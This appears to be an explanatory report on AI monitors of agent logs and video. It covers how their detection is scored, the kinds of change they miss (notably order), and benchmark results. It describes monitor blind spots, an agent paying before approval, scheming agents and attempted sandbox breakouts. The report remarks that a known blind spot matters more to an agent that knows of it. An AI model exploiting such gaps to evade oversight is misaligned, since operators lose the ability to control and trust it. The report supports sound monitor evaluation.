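# AI monitors that notice some kinds of change and miss others

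## What AI monitors do and how their detection is scored

An AI monitor is an AI system that reviews camera footage or the record of another AI system's work and flags what looks wrong. People use monitors because cameras and software agents produce far more material than anyone has time to review. Monitors detect some kinds of error much more readily than others.

Suppose a company lets a software agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by running commands and using other programs) pay its invoices, on condition that a manager approves each payment before the money moves. Two sessions leave these records:

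| Time | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Agent opens invoice for $4,800 | Agent opens invoice for $4,800 |
| 10:03 | Manager approves payment | Agent transfers $4,800 |
| 10:07 | Agent transfers $4,800 | Manager approves payment |

Both records contain the same three events and the same amount, but in session B the money left four minutes before anyone approved it, which the rule is meant to prevent. A monitor that only checks for an approval, a transfer and an amount that matches the invoice passes both sessions. To catch session B, it would have to check the order of the approval and the transfer, neither of which looks wrong by itself.

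### What a monitor receives

A trajectory is the ordered record of an agent's run. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that warns when an agent is heading for failure, represents a trajectory as a task *q* followed by steps *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on. Each step is a pair, *c*ₜ = (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ), made up of an action and the observation that came back. The action is often a tool call, which is a command to another program, such as an instruction to the bank to send $4,800. The observation is that program's reply. Swapping two steps makes a different trajectory, though a monitor might ignore the order.

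Designers often withhold part of the trajectory from the monitor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. This monitor receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to make a bad decision, and it removes the replies from tools because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. Anthropic accepts that this limits the monitor. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. The problem could be worse for the payment log. If the manager's approval reaches the agent as a reply from an approvals program, a monitor designed this way receives neither the approval nor its place in the sequence.

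Other monitors are given different information. The monitors in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), which look for agents secretly pursuing goals of their own, read what the agent did but not its private reasoning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises outside testers to let a monitor read the model's thinking as well as its actions and network traffic, and to tell the monitor what the exercise permits. A monitor that hasn't been told that approval must come first, for example, would have no reason to flag the payment in session B.

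A monitor's result also depends on when it runs. A live monitor has only the steps so far, which Huang and colleagues call the prefix. At 10:03 in session B, the prefix contains a transfer and no approval, so even the crude checklist would raise an alarm. At 10:08 the prefix contains both, so the same checklist wrongly passes the session despite having more evidence.

For footage, the monitor is usually a vision-language model, which takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. It usually receives a selection of still frames, a practice called frame sampling, rather than the whole video. According to Google's documentation, its Gemini models sample one frame per second by default, with a timestamp for every second. At that rate, the model receives one of every 30 frames from a camera that records 30 frames a second. The documentation warns that the model may miss details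 when there is rapid motion or a quick change of scene.

Sampling few frames keeps long videos within a model's token limit. Tokens are the small units in which models take in data, and a Gemini model uses 66 for a frame at low resolution or 258 at higher resolution. An hour of video at one low-resolution frame per second, with sound, takes roughly 360,000 tokens. At 30 frames per second, the images alone would take over 7 million, while the Gemini models that Google rates for three-hour videos can hold about a million at once. Several recent Gemini models also offer a mode in which the model chooses which stretches to load, and at what frame rate, based on the question. This saves many tokens on long recordings, but the model needs some cue to sample the right moment closely.

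### What a monitor returns, and who uses one

A monitor's simplest output is a flag. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) cut surveillance video into clips of one to three seconds and have a model label each one 1 for an anomaly or 0 for normal. Short clips allow a quick alarm, but no clip could contain two events that are minutes apart, such as an approval at 10:03 and a transfer at 10:07.

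Many monitors return a score instead, usually with an explanation. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* defines a monitor as a pair (*M*, *P*), a model plus its written instructions, so the same model with new instructions counts as a new monitor. The monitor writes out its reasoning and then gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10, which defaults to 5 if the model refuses or produces no usable number. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) instructs monitors to write their thoughts, a summary and a score from 0 to 100, where 50 means complete uncertainty. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code combines the two approaches. A fast first pass outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a second pass reasons about the same material only if the first outputs yes.

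By 2026 such monitors were in everyday use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in August the company made its monitor the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, instead of asking users to approve each action. Adobe uses it to supervise agents that build and check pricing pages, and the health company Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees. Anthropic also monitors its own models during testing. One monitor watches for attempts to break out of the test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Outside software, Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) reports growing use of AI to analyse police body-camera recordings.

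### Hits, misses and false alarms

Scoring a monitor requires sessions already known to be good or bad. A hit is a bad session that the monitor flags, a miss is a bad session that it passes, and a false alarm is a good session that it flags. The hit rate *H* is the share of bad sessions flagged, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of good sessions flagged. Huang and colleagues call the hit rate "recall", while Anthropic reports the miss rate, 1 − *H*, as the "false-negative rate".

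A monitor's scores depend on whether the tester counted single actions or whole runs. Anthropic's rates for Claude Code are per action, while those of Huang and colleagues are per run, where one alert at any step is enough to count. For example, a monitor that wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand has about a 5% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a session of 50 actions, if its errors are independent.

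A monitor that returns a score also needs an alarm threshold, the score at which it raises the alarm. Lowering the threshold increases both hits and false alarms. Yao and colleagues make the fair complaint that operators of surveillance systems have to pick this number without any principled criterion. One workable method is to decide first how many false alarms to tolerate. Huang and colleagues do this by applying their monitor to runs known to have succeeded and setting the threshold so that it should flag about 10% of them. The hit rate is then whatever the monitor achieves at that threshold.

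Because the threshold can move, neither rate alone shows how good a monitor is. Sensitivity is how well the monitor tells bad cases from good ones, apart from how readily it raises an alarm. (Doctors often use the word for the hit rate alone, which invites confusion.) The idea comes from signal detection theory, for which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulae. The best-known measure is

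*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Picture the scores of good sessions as one bell curve and the scores of bad sessions as another of the same width. Then *d*′ is the distance between the two peaks. At zero the curves coincide and the monitor is guessing. A monitor with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate has a *d*′ of about 2.9, and it keeps that value wherever the operator puts the threshold.

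### When bad sessions are rare

If that monitor reviews 10,000 sessions, of which 10 are bad, it catches 9 of the bad ones. It also flags 5% of the other 9,990, which is about 500 false alarms. Someone then has to review about 509 flagged sessions to find the 9 bad ones, so fewer than 2% of the alarms are genuine.

The culprit is the base rate, the share of all sessions that are bad, here one in a thousand. Writing it as *p*, the share of alarms that are genuine is

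*pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this point about programs that watch computer systems for break-ins, and argues that their false-alarm rate is the limiting factor. In the example above, raising the hit rate to 100% increases the genuine share of alarms to only 2%, while keeping the hit rate at 90% and cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% increases it to 15%.

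Moving the threshold helps only up to a point. Here is the same monitor, with the same sensitivity, at three settings:

| Setting | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Bad sessions caught, of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1% | 73% | about 7 | about 100 |
| Middle | 5% | 90% | 9 | about 500 |
| Loose | 20% | 98% | nearly 10 | about 2,000 |

Which row is best depends on how harmful a miss would be and how many people are available to check alarms. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* treats high false-alarm rates as impractical because the alarms would overwhelm the more expensive review that comes next. Anthropic ran a first scan over roughly 481 million transcripts when it was looking for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. A filter with a 5% false-alarm rate would have sent about 24 million of them on for a closer look.

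### Why one overall score can mislead

Accuracy, the share of all sessions that the monitor judges correctly, is close to useless here. The monitor with 9 catches and 500 false alarms judges about 95% of the 10,000 sessions correctly. A monitor that never raises an alarm catches nothing, yet it judges 9,990 sessions correctly, for an accuracy of 99.9%.

Balanced accuracy fixes this by giving bad and good sessions equal weight. It averages the share of bad sessions flagged and the share of good sessions passed, or (*H* + 1 − *F*) / 2. The silent monitor flags 0% of the bad sessions and passes 100% of the good ones, so it scores 50%. A monitor that flags everything also scores 50%, as does a coin toss. The working monitor scores (90 + 95) / 2 = 92.5%. This score doesn't reflect the 500 false alarms, because the formula leaves out the base rate, so anyone planning to use the monitor still has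 to do the calculation in the previous section.

Balanced accuracy also doesn't show whether a monitor consistently misses one kind of error. Suppose nine of the ten bad sessions in the payment log contain a wrong item, such as a payment to an unknown account, and the tenth, session B, has all the right items in the wrong order. The checklist monitor catches the nine and misses session B, so its hit rate is 90% and, with the usual 5% of false alarms, its balanced accuracy is 92.5%. A second monitor with the same false-alarm rate that notices every kind of error, but misses one bad session in ten at random, would have the same hit rate and balanced accuracy.

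The second monitor has a 90% chance of catching the next session like B, while the checklist monitor flags such a session about 5% of the time, no more often than it flags a clean one. Lowering the checklist monitor's threshold won't help, because it gives sessions A and B the same score, so any setting that flags one also flags the other.

The overall hit rate also depends on the mix of errors the tester includes, because it is an average of the hit rates for each sort of error, weighted by how often each sort appears. If half of the bad sessions had their steps in the wrong order, the same checklist monitor's hit rate would drop from 90% to a little over 50%, and its balanced accuracy would drop to about 74%.

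The remedy is to report a detection profile, which lists the monitor's scores separately for each kind of change, such as content, order, speed or count. The checklist monitor's profile would show a balanced accuracy of 97.5% on wrong items and 50% on wrong order. An operator who knows that payments sometimes go out before approval can see from this that the monitor won't catch the problem. The gap matters even more if the person making the payments also knows about it.

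## The kinds of change a monitor may have to notice

A detection profile needs an agreed list of the ways in which two recordings can differ. One can write down any recording, whether footage or a trajectory, as a list of events, each with a description, a start time and an end time. Each kind of change in this table alters one feature of such a list:

| Kind of change | What differs between two recordings | Example in footage | Example in an agent's log |
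|---|---|---|---|
| Content | One event or object has a different description | A worker wears a cap instead of a hard hat | The payment goes to an unknown account |
| Omission | One event is absent and nothing takes its place | A guard walks past a door without trying the handle | No approval appears |
| Order | The same events occupy each other's places | A worker reaches into a machine and then switches it off | The transfer comes before the approval |
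| Direction | One movement or trend runs the opposite way | A car drives up the exit ramp | The error rate climbs from 1% to 9% over five checks instead of falling from 9% to 1% |
| Speed | One event progresses at a different rate | A forklift crosses the yard at 25 km/h instead of 8 | The agent sends 300 emails at ten a second instead of ten a minute |
| Duration | One event lasts for a different length of time | A fire door stands open for 40 minutes instead of 40 seconds | The agent keeps administrator access for six hours instead of ten minutes |
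| Count | One event happens a different number of times | A mechanic tightens four wheel nuts instead of five | The agent pays the same invoice twice |
| Clock time | Every event moves by the same amount | A delivery reaches a windowless storeroom at 3 a.m. instead of 3 p.m. | A routine session runs on Sunday night instead of Tuesday afternoon |
| Identity over time | Two appearances belong to two individuals instead of one | One person leaves a suitcase and another in the same coat collects it | The agent tests one file and installs another with the same name |
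| Between runs | Each recording is acceptable alone, but the two disagree | A shelf holds 11 boxes on Monday and 10 on Tuesday, and neither day's footage shows anyone touching it | The agent grants a refund in one run and refuses an identical request in another |

A single frame is enough to show the missing hard hat. *What's the Catch?* (Hradil and Sánchez Villegas, 2026) calls this a frame-level anomaly, and calls a problem that appears only across several frames a temporal anomaly. Most entries in the table are temporal anomalies, but whether a change counts as one depends partly on how it is recorded. A single frame can show the 3 a.m. delivery if there is a clock in the corner. A still of the car on the ramp shows which way it faces but not whether it is reversing, while one line of a log can show that the agent copied files from the backup to the live server.

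*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a test of video models, uses eleven categories. Many of them match rows of the table, but they also include force (whether someone opens a door gently or violently), the size of a movement, and cause (whether the first or second press of a switch turns off the light). A monitor in a care home might well need to notice force, so the ten kinds above are a working list that testers can add to.

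### "Before" and "after" are two relations out of thirteen

Events take time, so their order can be more complicated than in the payment log. Suppose an agent has to back up a database before changing its structure. The backup runs from 02:00 to 02:20. In one session the change runs from 02:30 to 02:50, and in another it runs from 02:10 to 02:30. The backup starts first both times, but in the second session the change starts before the backup finishes, so the backup copies a partly changed database. A monitor that compares only start times accepts both sessions.

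*Maintaining Knowledge about Temporal Intervals* (Allen, 1983) lists every way two intervals can be positioned relative to each other. *X*⁻ and *X*⁺ are the start and end of interval *X*, and *Y*⁻ and *Y*⁺ are the start and end of interval *Y*. In the examples, *Y* is the change that runs from 02:10 to 02:30.

| Relation | Condition | Example of *X* | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X* before *Y* | *X*⁺ < *Y*⁻ | 02:00–02:05 | *X* after *Y* |
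| *X* meets *Y* | *X*⁺ = *Y*⁻ | 02:00–02:10 | *X* met by *Y* |
| *X* overlaps *Y* | *X*⁻ < *Y*⁻ < *X*⁺ < *Y*⁺ | 02:00–02:20 | *X* overlapped by *Y* |
| *X* starts *Y* | *X*⁻ = *Y*⁻ and *X*⁺ < *Y*⁺ | 02:10–02:20 | *X* started by *Y* |
| *X* during *Y* | *X*⁻ > *Y*⁻ and *X*⁺ < *Y*⁺ | 02:15–02:20 | *X* contains *Y* |
| *X* finishes *Y* | *X*⁻ > *Y*⁻ and *X*⁺ = *Y*⁺ | 02:20–02:30 | *X* finished by *Y* |
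| *X* equals *Y* | *X*⁻ = *Y*⁻ and *X*⁺ = *Y*⁺ | 02:10–02:30 | the same |

Six relations each have an inverse, and "equals" is its own inverse, which makes 13. There can't be any more. Each endpoint of *X* can fall in five positions: before *Y* starts, at its start, inside it, at its end, or after it. Since *X* can't end before it starts, its two endpoints have 15 possible combinations. Two of these would have *X* start and end at the same instant, either at *Y*'s start or at *Y*'s end, and excluding them leaves 13.

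"Before" and "after" apply only when there is a gap between the events. In "meets" and "met by", one event ends exactly when the other begins, and in the other nine relations the events share some time. A rule often permits several relations at once. For example, "The backup and the change must never run together" permits only before, after, meets and met by. Allen points out that a system that stores only chains of before and after can't express this rule, because it would have to specify which event came first. It would also need a way to store "either one or the other".

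The monitor's input may not be enough to tell which relation holds. At one frame per second, a half-second gap between two events may look the same as no gap. Some logs record only when each command finished. If such a log shows that the backup finished before the change did, five relations are still possible (before, meets, overlaps, starts and during), and the last three would ruin the backup.

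None of the thirteen relations gives a length or a date. The backup might come a minute or a year before the change. Allen therefore handled durations in a second network and proposed a separate system for dates. This separation is a good reason to score order, duration and clock time separately, but they aren't fully independent. If *X* happens during *Y*, *X* must be shorter than *Y*, so some changes of order force a change of duration.

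### Changing one thing at a time

This report calls two recordings a matched pair when they differ in only one kind of change and match in every other respect. If they also differ in something else, a monitor can use that difference to tell them apart, so its score is weak evidence of whether it notices the kind of change under test.

Hradil and Sánchez Villegas tested models on short sequences, mostly of four to eight frames, from driving scenes, diving competitions and computer-generated collisions. They made temporal anomalies by swapping two neighbouring frames, which leaves every picture intact. They made frame-level anomalies by replacing one frame with random noise, which leaves the length of the sequence and the order of the other frames intact. They also removed frames that looked almost identical to the one before, since swapping those would make no visible difference. The models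 noticed the noise far more often than the swap.

Few kinds of change are this easy to isolate. Playing a clip backwards keeps every frame and the total length, but it can change several things at once. For a ball rolling across a table, it changes only the direction. But if someone picks up a cup and then a book, it swaps the order of the events and also turns picking up into putting down. In a reversed clip of a chimney, the smoke sinks into it. In *Vinoground*, an earlier test of video models, Zhang, Cai and Lee (2024) object to reversed clips because they show things that can't happen, and report that models do much better on them than on natural footage. A monitor might flag the smoke because it breaks the laws of physics, yet miss the car on the exit ramp, which breaks only a traffic rule.

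Reversed clips can also make a model look worse than it is. Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, gave seven models 95 reversed clips. Six of the models, when they were wrong, mostly reported the event as it would run forwards. For example, a reversed time-lapse of a building going up shows a demolition, but models answered that the building was "being constructed". That error might come from an expectation about buildings rather than an inability to perceive direction.

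Rahman recommends using movements that look natural both ways. *VLM-SubtleBench* (2026) asks models which of two frames came first, so its annotators kept only pairs whose order could not be reversed, because two stills of a person pacing a room would not show which came first. A clip of the same person, however, is a fair test of whether a model can tell if they walked left or right.

Mirroring a clip also turns left into right, and it keeps events in their original order. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses both mirrored and reversed clips to train video models. But mirroring alters every frame. If a person walks forwards, a single still of them facing right reveals their direction, so the pair no longer tests whether the model followed the movement.

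A tester can't change speed alone, because distance equals speed multiplied by duration. A forklift that crosses the same yard faster arrives sooner, and one that drives faster for the same time goes further. For repeated movements, such as a worker stacking boxes, the number of repetitions changes instead of the distance. The best a tester can do is build some pairs of clips with the distance fixed and others with the duration fixed. A monitor that flags the faster forklift in both sets isn't just reacting to the length of the clip. Speeding up the playback adds the number of frames as another cue, because at one frame per second a clip at double speed yields half as many.

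Speed is also distinct from order, although judging either takes more than one frame. Rahman separated them by shuffling the frames. On questions about speed, two families of models scored 11 percentage points higher with the whole video than with a single frame, but shuffling lowered their scores by only 1 to 5 points. On questions about order, shuffling lowered their scores by 30 points or more. Judging speed therefore required several frames but hardly depended on their sequence, presumably because the distances between an object's positions are informative in any order.

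A missing step can count as a change of content or of sequence. If the payment log contains no approval, a checklist flags a missing item, while a monitor that checks order flags a transfer with no approval before it. The table classes the change as an omission if the approval appears nowhere in the recording, and as a change of order if it appears in the wrong place. A live monitor can't tell which applies at 10:03 in session B, because the approval might still arrive. Repeated steps also have to be counted. If three payments need three approvals and the log contains two, a checklist that only tests for the presence of an approval will miss the problem.

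Deleting a step to make a test pair also changes the timing, because the tester must either leave a gap in the timestamps or move every later event up to close it. A monitor could react to the gap without detecting the missing step, so the good recording should have an equally long pause somewhere harmless.

### Why a monitor that ignores order scores exactly 50%

If a monitor's verdict depends only on which frames are present, it can't distinguish a sequence from a reordering of the same frames, however well it recognises what is in them.

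Let *S* = (*f*₁, *f*₂, …, *f*ₙ) be a sequence of frames and let *S*′ contain the same frames in another order. Write *B*(*S*) for the frames of *S* without their positions, like photographs tipped out of an album into a bag. By assumption, the monitor's verdict is some function *g* of the bag:

*V*(*S*) = *g*(*B*(*S*)).

Reordering the frames doesn't change what is in the bag, so *B*(*S*) = *B*(*S*′), and therefore *V*(*S*) = *V*(*S*′).

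Suppose *S* is good and *S*′ is bad. The monitor either flags both or passes both, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as if it flagged everything or nothing. If the monitor is partly random and flags a given bag with probability *p*, its expected hit rate and false-alarm rate both equal *p*, so its expected balanced accuracy is still 50%.

The same argument applies to any information that a monitor doesn't use. A monitor that receives the steps in order but without timestamps can't tell whether a door was open for 40 seconds or 40 minutes if the steps are otherwise the same. A monitor that reviews each run separately and keeps no record of the others can't notice that two runs are inconsistent.

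Timestamps can help a monitor that ignores the order of entries. The approval is timestamped 10:03 in session A and 10:07 in session B, so the two sessions' entries differ even when order is ignored. The monitor can then catch session B if it compares the two times.

A score near 50% on reordered pairs doesn't prove that a monitor ignores order. A monitor that registers the order but doesn't treat it as relevant would get the same score. When a model has scored well, shuffling the frames tests whether its score depended on their order. *ORDO* (2026), which describes a way of training video models to follow motion, applies this check to the caption questions in Vinoground, which have two options each. With shuffled frames, every model fell to between 51.0% and 54.2%, so whatever they had scored above that depended on receiving the frames in order.

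### Measuring a profile with matched pairs

To measure a profile, a tester builds a set of matched pairs of recordings, one good and one bad, for each kind of change. The monitor reviews each recording separately. Joint scoring gives credit for a pair only if the monitor flags the bad recording and passes the good one. Tossing a coin for each recording would get credit for about 25% of pairs. A monitor that always flags, always passes or never registers the change gets no credit, although its balanced accuracy is 50%.

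Li and colleagues make the scoring stricter by adding a second question. In one of their examples, a girl walks through a park faster and faster in the first video, and slower and slower in the second. The two questions are whether she is walking faster and faster, and whether she is walking slower and slower. The model receives one video and one question at a time, and gets credit only if all four answers are right. Random guessing gets all four right (1/2)⁴ = 6.25% of the time. A model that always answers yes gets two of the four right, so it gets no credit.

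They also checked that nobody could pass the test without following the video. Human reviewers confirmed that the two videos shared the same objects and background and differed only in the intended way. OpenAI's GPT-5 earned credit on 1.5% of the instances when given the questions with no video, and on 3.0% when given shuffled frames. Both figures are below the 6.25% expected from guessing. A model with no video can score below that level because it tends to give the same answer whenever it gets the same question, and that answer must be wrong for one of the two videos.

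Joint scores are lower than ordinary accuracy because they give credit only when all four answers are right. A model that answers 80% of single questions correctly, with independent errors, gets all four right 41% of the time. In the main test by Li and colleagues, the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, answered 76.2% of single questions correctly and got full credit on 48.2% of instances.

The rate for random guessing is also easy to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues ask a model to match two videos with two captions, which takes four choices, and give this rate as 16.67%. That is right for models that assign a similarity score to every combination of video and caption, because the two correct combinations come top in one out of six random rankings. But most of the models they tested picked A or B four times, and guessing would get all four right only 6.25% of the time. Several of those models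 scored between 6% and 10%. Zhang and colleagues treat these scores as worse than chance, but they are about what guessing would produce.

Guessing rates can also differ between kinds of change. In *Chronological Blindness*, a test that uses computer-drawn images, Goswami and Deep (2026) ask models whether a sequence runs forwards or backwards, where guessing gives 50%. They also ask which of four images doesn't belong (25%) and which of six units of time separates two images (about 17%). A raw score of 50% would be worthless on the reversal task and quite good on the time gap. The simplest solution is to use the same form of question for every kind. Failing that, a tester can rescale each score as

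(score − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate),

which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. On this scale, 60% with two options and 40% with four options both come to 0.2.

Pairs have another advantage when a monitor returns a suspicion score, because some recordings get higher scores than others for reasons unrelated to the change under test. *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations in Video LLM-as-a-Judge via Self-Generated Comparisons* (2026) measures this in models that grade how well a description fits a video. Each video had one description with the events in the right order and one with them in the wrong order. The average of the two grades varied from video to video about twice as much as the gap between them. When all the videos were pooled, a correctly ordered description outscored a wrongly ordered one only 54% of the time. Subtracting each video's average raised this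 to 69%.

A matched pair cancels such differences, so it is a good test of whether a monitor registers a change at all. But a deployed monitor has no matched partner for each recording and must apply one threshold to all of them. A profile should therefore include both how often the bad recording outscores its partner and the balanced accuracy at the threshold the operator will use.

Testers need some harmless changes too. Du and colleagues train models to change their answer when the relevant property changes and keep it the same otherwise. Playing a clip backwards may reverse a car's direction but not its colour. For the payment log, a tester could swap two steps whose order doesn't matter, such as opening the invoice and opening the supplier's address. Without such cases, a monitor that flags every unfamiliar order would score very well on order but give its operator too many false alarms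 in use.

### How many trials a profile needs

Small tests can't distinguish a weak monitor from a guessing one. Count each verdict on one recording as a trial. Half the recordings in a set of matched pairs are bad, so balanced accuracy is simply the share of trials that the monitor gets right. If its true accuracy is *p*, the number of independent trials needed to tell it from 50% is about

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]².

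The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% test, which gives a false positive for a guessing monitor one time in twenty. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, so the test detects a real difference four times out of five. For a monitor with a true accuracy of 55%, the formula gives (1.398 / 0.05)², or about 780 trials. For 60%, it gives (1.39 / 0.1)², or about 195. Halving the difference from chance roughly quadruples the number of trials. A profile of ten kinds of change, with enough trials to detect 55% accuracy on each, would need about 7,800 trials, or 3,900 matched pairs.

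The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and they often aren't. TimeBlind contains 600 instances and 2,400 trials, but *ORDO* reports that these use only 280 distinct pairs of videos. If a model misreads one video, it may get several questions about it wrong, so the 2,400 trials carry less information than 2,400 independent trials would. *ORDO* therefore estimates the margin of error using each pair of videos, rather than each answer, as the unit.

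Dividing a test into kinds of change leaves even fewer instances of each. About a third of the instances in TimeBlind, roughly 200, concern the attributes of an event. They are split between speed, force, size of movement, direction, duration and repetition, an average of 33 each. With 33 instances, a joint score of 50% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, even if every instance is independent.

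## What tests of video models show

TimeCatch (Hradil and Sánchez Villegas, August 2026) uses swapped frames and noise to compare order with content more directly than any other test. It covers five small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its scores are therefore a fair guide to how a cheap monitor would perform, but a poor one for the strongest systems, which other researchers have tested in other ways.

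### Swapped frames and noise

The model receives a sequence of stills and a sentence describing the scene. It must say yes or no to whether the sequence contains a swap. A separate control task asks the same about a frame of noise. Half the sequences are faulty, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In two further tasks, the model is told that there is a fault and has to locate it.

The 6,889 sequences come from four datasets: 4,997 show computer-generated collisions in 3D, 858 show flat shapes colliding, 696 show driving and 338 show competitive dives. Each range below runs from a model's worst dataset to its best.

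| | Detects a swap | Detects noise | Locates a swap | Locates noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.3–50.7% | 60.3–71.6% | 13.1–29.9% | 42.0–73.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.9–57.4% | 93.3–99.6% | 24.5–43.2% | 92.7–99.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.0–56.2% | 76.6–82.0% | 14.7–29.9% | 33.6–88.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 47.9–53.2% | 58.1–77.7% | 14.3–21.6% | 30.9–65.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 49.6–50.6% | 66.7–77.2% | 9.8–33.1% | 16.4–29.6% |
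| People | 75.0–91.7% | not tested | 83.3–88.9% | not tested |

Qwen3-VL-8B had the best score for detecting a swap, 57.4% on the dives, and the best for detecting noise, 99.6% on the driving scenes. It was the only one of the five models to detect noise almost perfectly while doing little better than guessing on order. The other four misjudged between 18% and 42% of the sequences in the noise task, although a frame of pure static is a very obvious fault, and were no better than guessing, or barely better, at detecting swaps.

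The scores for locating a swap look better than they are because the guessing rate they are compared with is too low. Hradil and Sánchez Villegas put that rate at 4.3% to 13.2%, depending on the dataset, which is right for a model that names any two frames at random. But they tell the model that the swapped frames are neighbours. A model that picked a neighbouring pair at random would be right about 15% of the time on the 3D collisions and nearly 30% of the time on the dives. Four of the models scored at about this higher rate. Qwen3-VL-8B beat it by roughly 4 to 14 percentage points, so it had detected something about the order of the frames, even though its yes-or-no answers barely showed it.

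People did far better than the models, but the abstract is generous in calling their scores near-ceiling, since they misjudged one sequence in four on the dataset they found hardest. The 24 participants saw the same stills and descriptions as the models and could flip back and forth between frames. Each dataset's score is based on only about 40 judgements, so it could easily be off by ten points in either direction.

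### How much of the gap is down to the noise

Hradil and Sánchez Villegas point out that they didn't match the two faults for difficulty. Noise is much easier to notice than a swap, so some of the gap may come from that difference rather than from any special trouble with time.

The human scores allow a rough estimate of how much the subtlety of swaps contributes to the model's lower score on them. Averaged over the four datasets, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 96.3% on noise and 53.6% on swaps, a gap of about 43 points. People averaged 83.8% on swaps. Nobody tested them on noise, but it's safe to assume they would spot a frame of static nearly every time, so the subtlety of swaps lowers human scores by about 16 points. If it lowered the model's score by the same amount, it would explain 16 of the 43 points and leave 27 unexplained. This is only a guide, because people and models may find different things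 hard.

Two other observations support the same conclusion. Accuracy rose only slightly when the two swapped frames looked very different from each other, which suggests that the models' errors weren't just due to the swaps being too subtle. The low swap scores also don't depend on the noise task, since on the same kind of sequence people were right 84% of the time and the models about half the time. A fairer control, which Hradil and Sánchez Villegas suggest for future work, would replace a frame with a plausible but wrong one, such as a still from another dive.

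### What raised the scores

Hradil and Sánchez Villegas tried several changes, mostly on the Qwen3-VL family. Swap detection improved with model size, especially between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but noise detection improved more. Rewording the question in four ways made little difference, even when the wording told the model to check every transition in turn. Letting the model reason at length before answering helped on some datasets and hurt on others. Swap detection stayed near 50% with sequences of up to 16 frames.

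Deleting the scene description had a much bigger effect on two of the four datasets. Without it, Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 57.4%, the best score under the main set-up, to 74.6% on the dives, and from 51.9% to 58.9% on the 3D collisions. Its scores on the other two datasets hardly changed. This should worry anyone who gives a monitor captions meant to help it interpret footage. A correct description of a dive doesn't help the model tell whether the frames are in order, and it may distract the model from checking.

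Training helped most. The 2-billion-parameter version scored 49.6% on the 3D collisions. After Hradil and Sánchez Villegas trained it on swapped and intact sequences from that dataset, it scored 96.5% on collisions it hadn't seen. On datasets it hadn't trained on, it scored 68.1% for dives, 63.6% for flat shapes and 52.7% for driving. Even a very small model can learn to notice swaps, but what it learns from coloured blocks carries over poorly to driving videos.

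### Two models with the same total and different weak spots

TimeBlind (Li et al., February 2026) covers many more kinds of change and includes larger models. Under its strict scoring of matched pairs, guessing would score 6.25%, and people scored 98.2%. The two best models were OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025).

| What differs between the two videos | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
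|---|---|---|
| The action (placing or pushing, for example) | 62.5% | 49.4% |
| How an object changes | 55.2% | 49.0% |
| Speed | 21.4% | 58.3% |
| Force | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| Size of movement | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| Direction | 40.0% | 23.1% |
| Duration | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Number of repetitions | 30.6% | 26.5% |
| Order and overlap of events | 49.1% | 69.0% |
| Cause | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| Comparison between two events | 45.5% | 50.0% |
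| All instances | 46.3% | 48.2% |

The total scores of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 are only two points apart, so they give little reason to choose one over the other as a monitor. The choice matters much more when the task is known. Gemini 3 Pro looks much better at catching a speeding forklift, while GPT-5 looks much better at catching a car that goes up the exit ramp. Li and colleagues conclude that models in general are weakest on the attributes of an event, such as speed and force. That is true on average, but Gemini 3 Pro handled speed better than it handled the identity of the action.

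Some of these differences could be noise. GPT-5's percentages are consistent with a test of about 28 instances on speed, 18 on force and 20 on duration. With 28 instances, a 37-point gap on speed is unlikely to be due to chance. The 75% on duration is less certain, with a margin of error of about 19 points. Gemini's scores may come from a slightly different set, since no whole number of correct answers out of 28 gives 58.3%.

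Both models did badly on repetitions. GPT-5's overall score also stayed low with the most reasoning, at 49.6% on a random 30% of the test, and with 16 frames per video instead of one frame per second, at 50.9%.

### Faults that people find no harder

Another test is much less open to the objection about conspicuous noise. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) edited videos of everyday household activity. They created spatial anomalies by inserting objects, shifting colours or adding noise, and temporal anomalies by shuffling frames, mixing in other scenes or cutting out several seconds. They then asked 12 models what, if anything, was wrong, and used another model to grade the answers.

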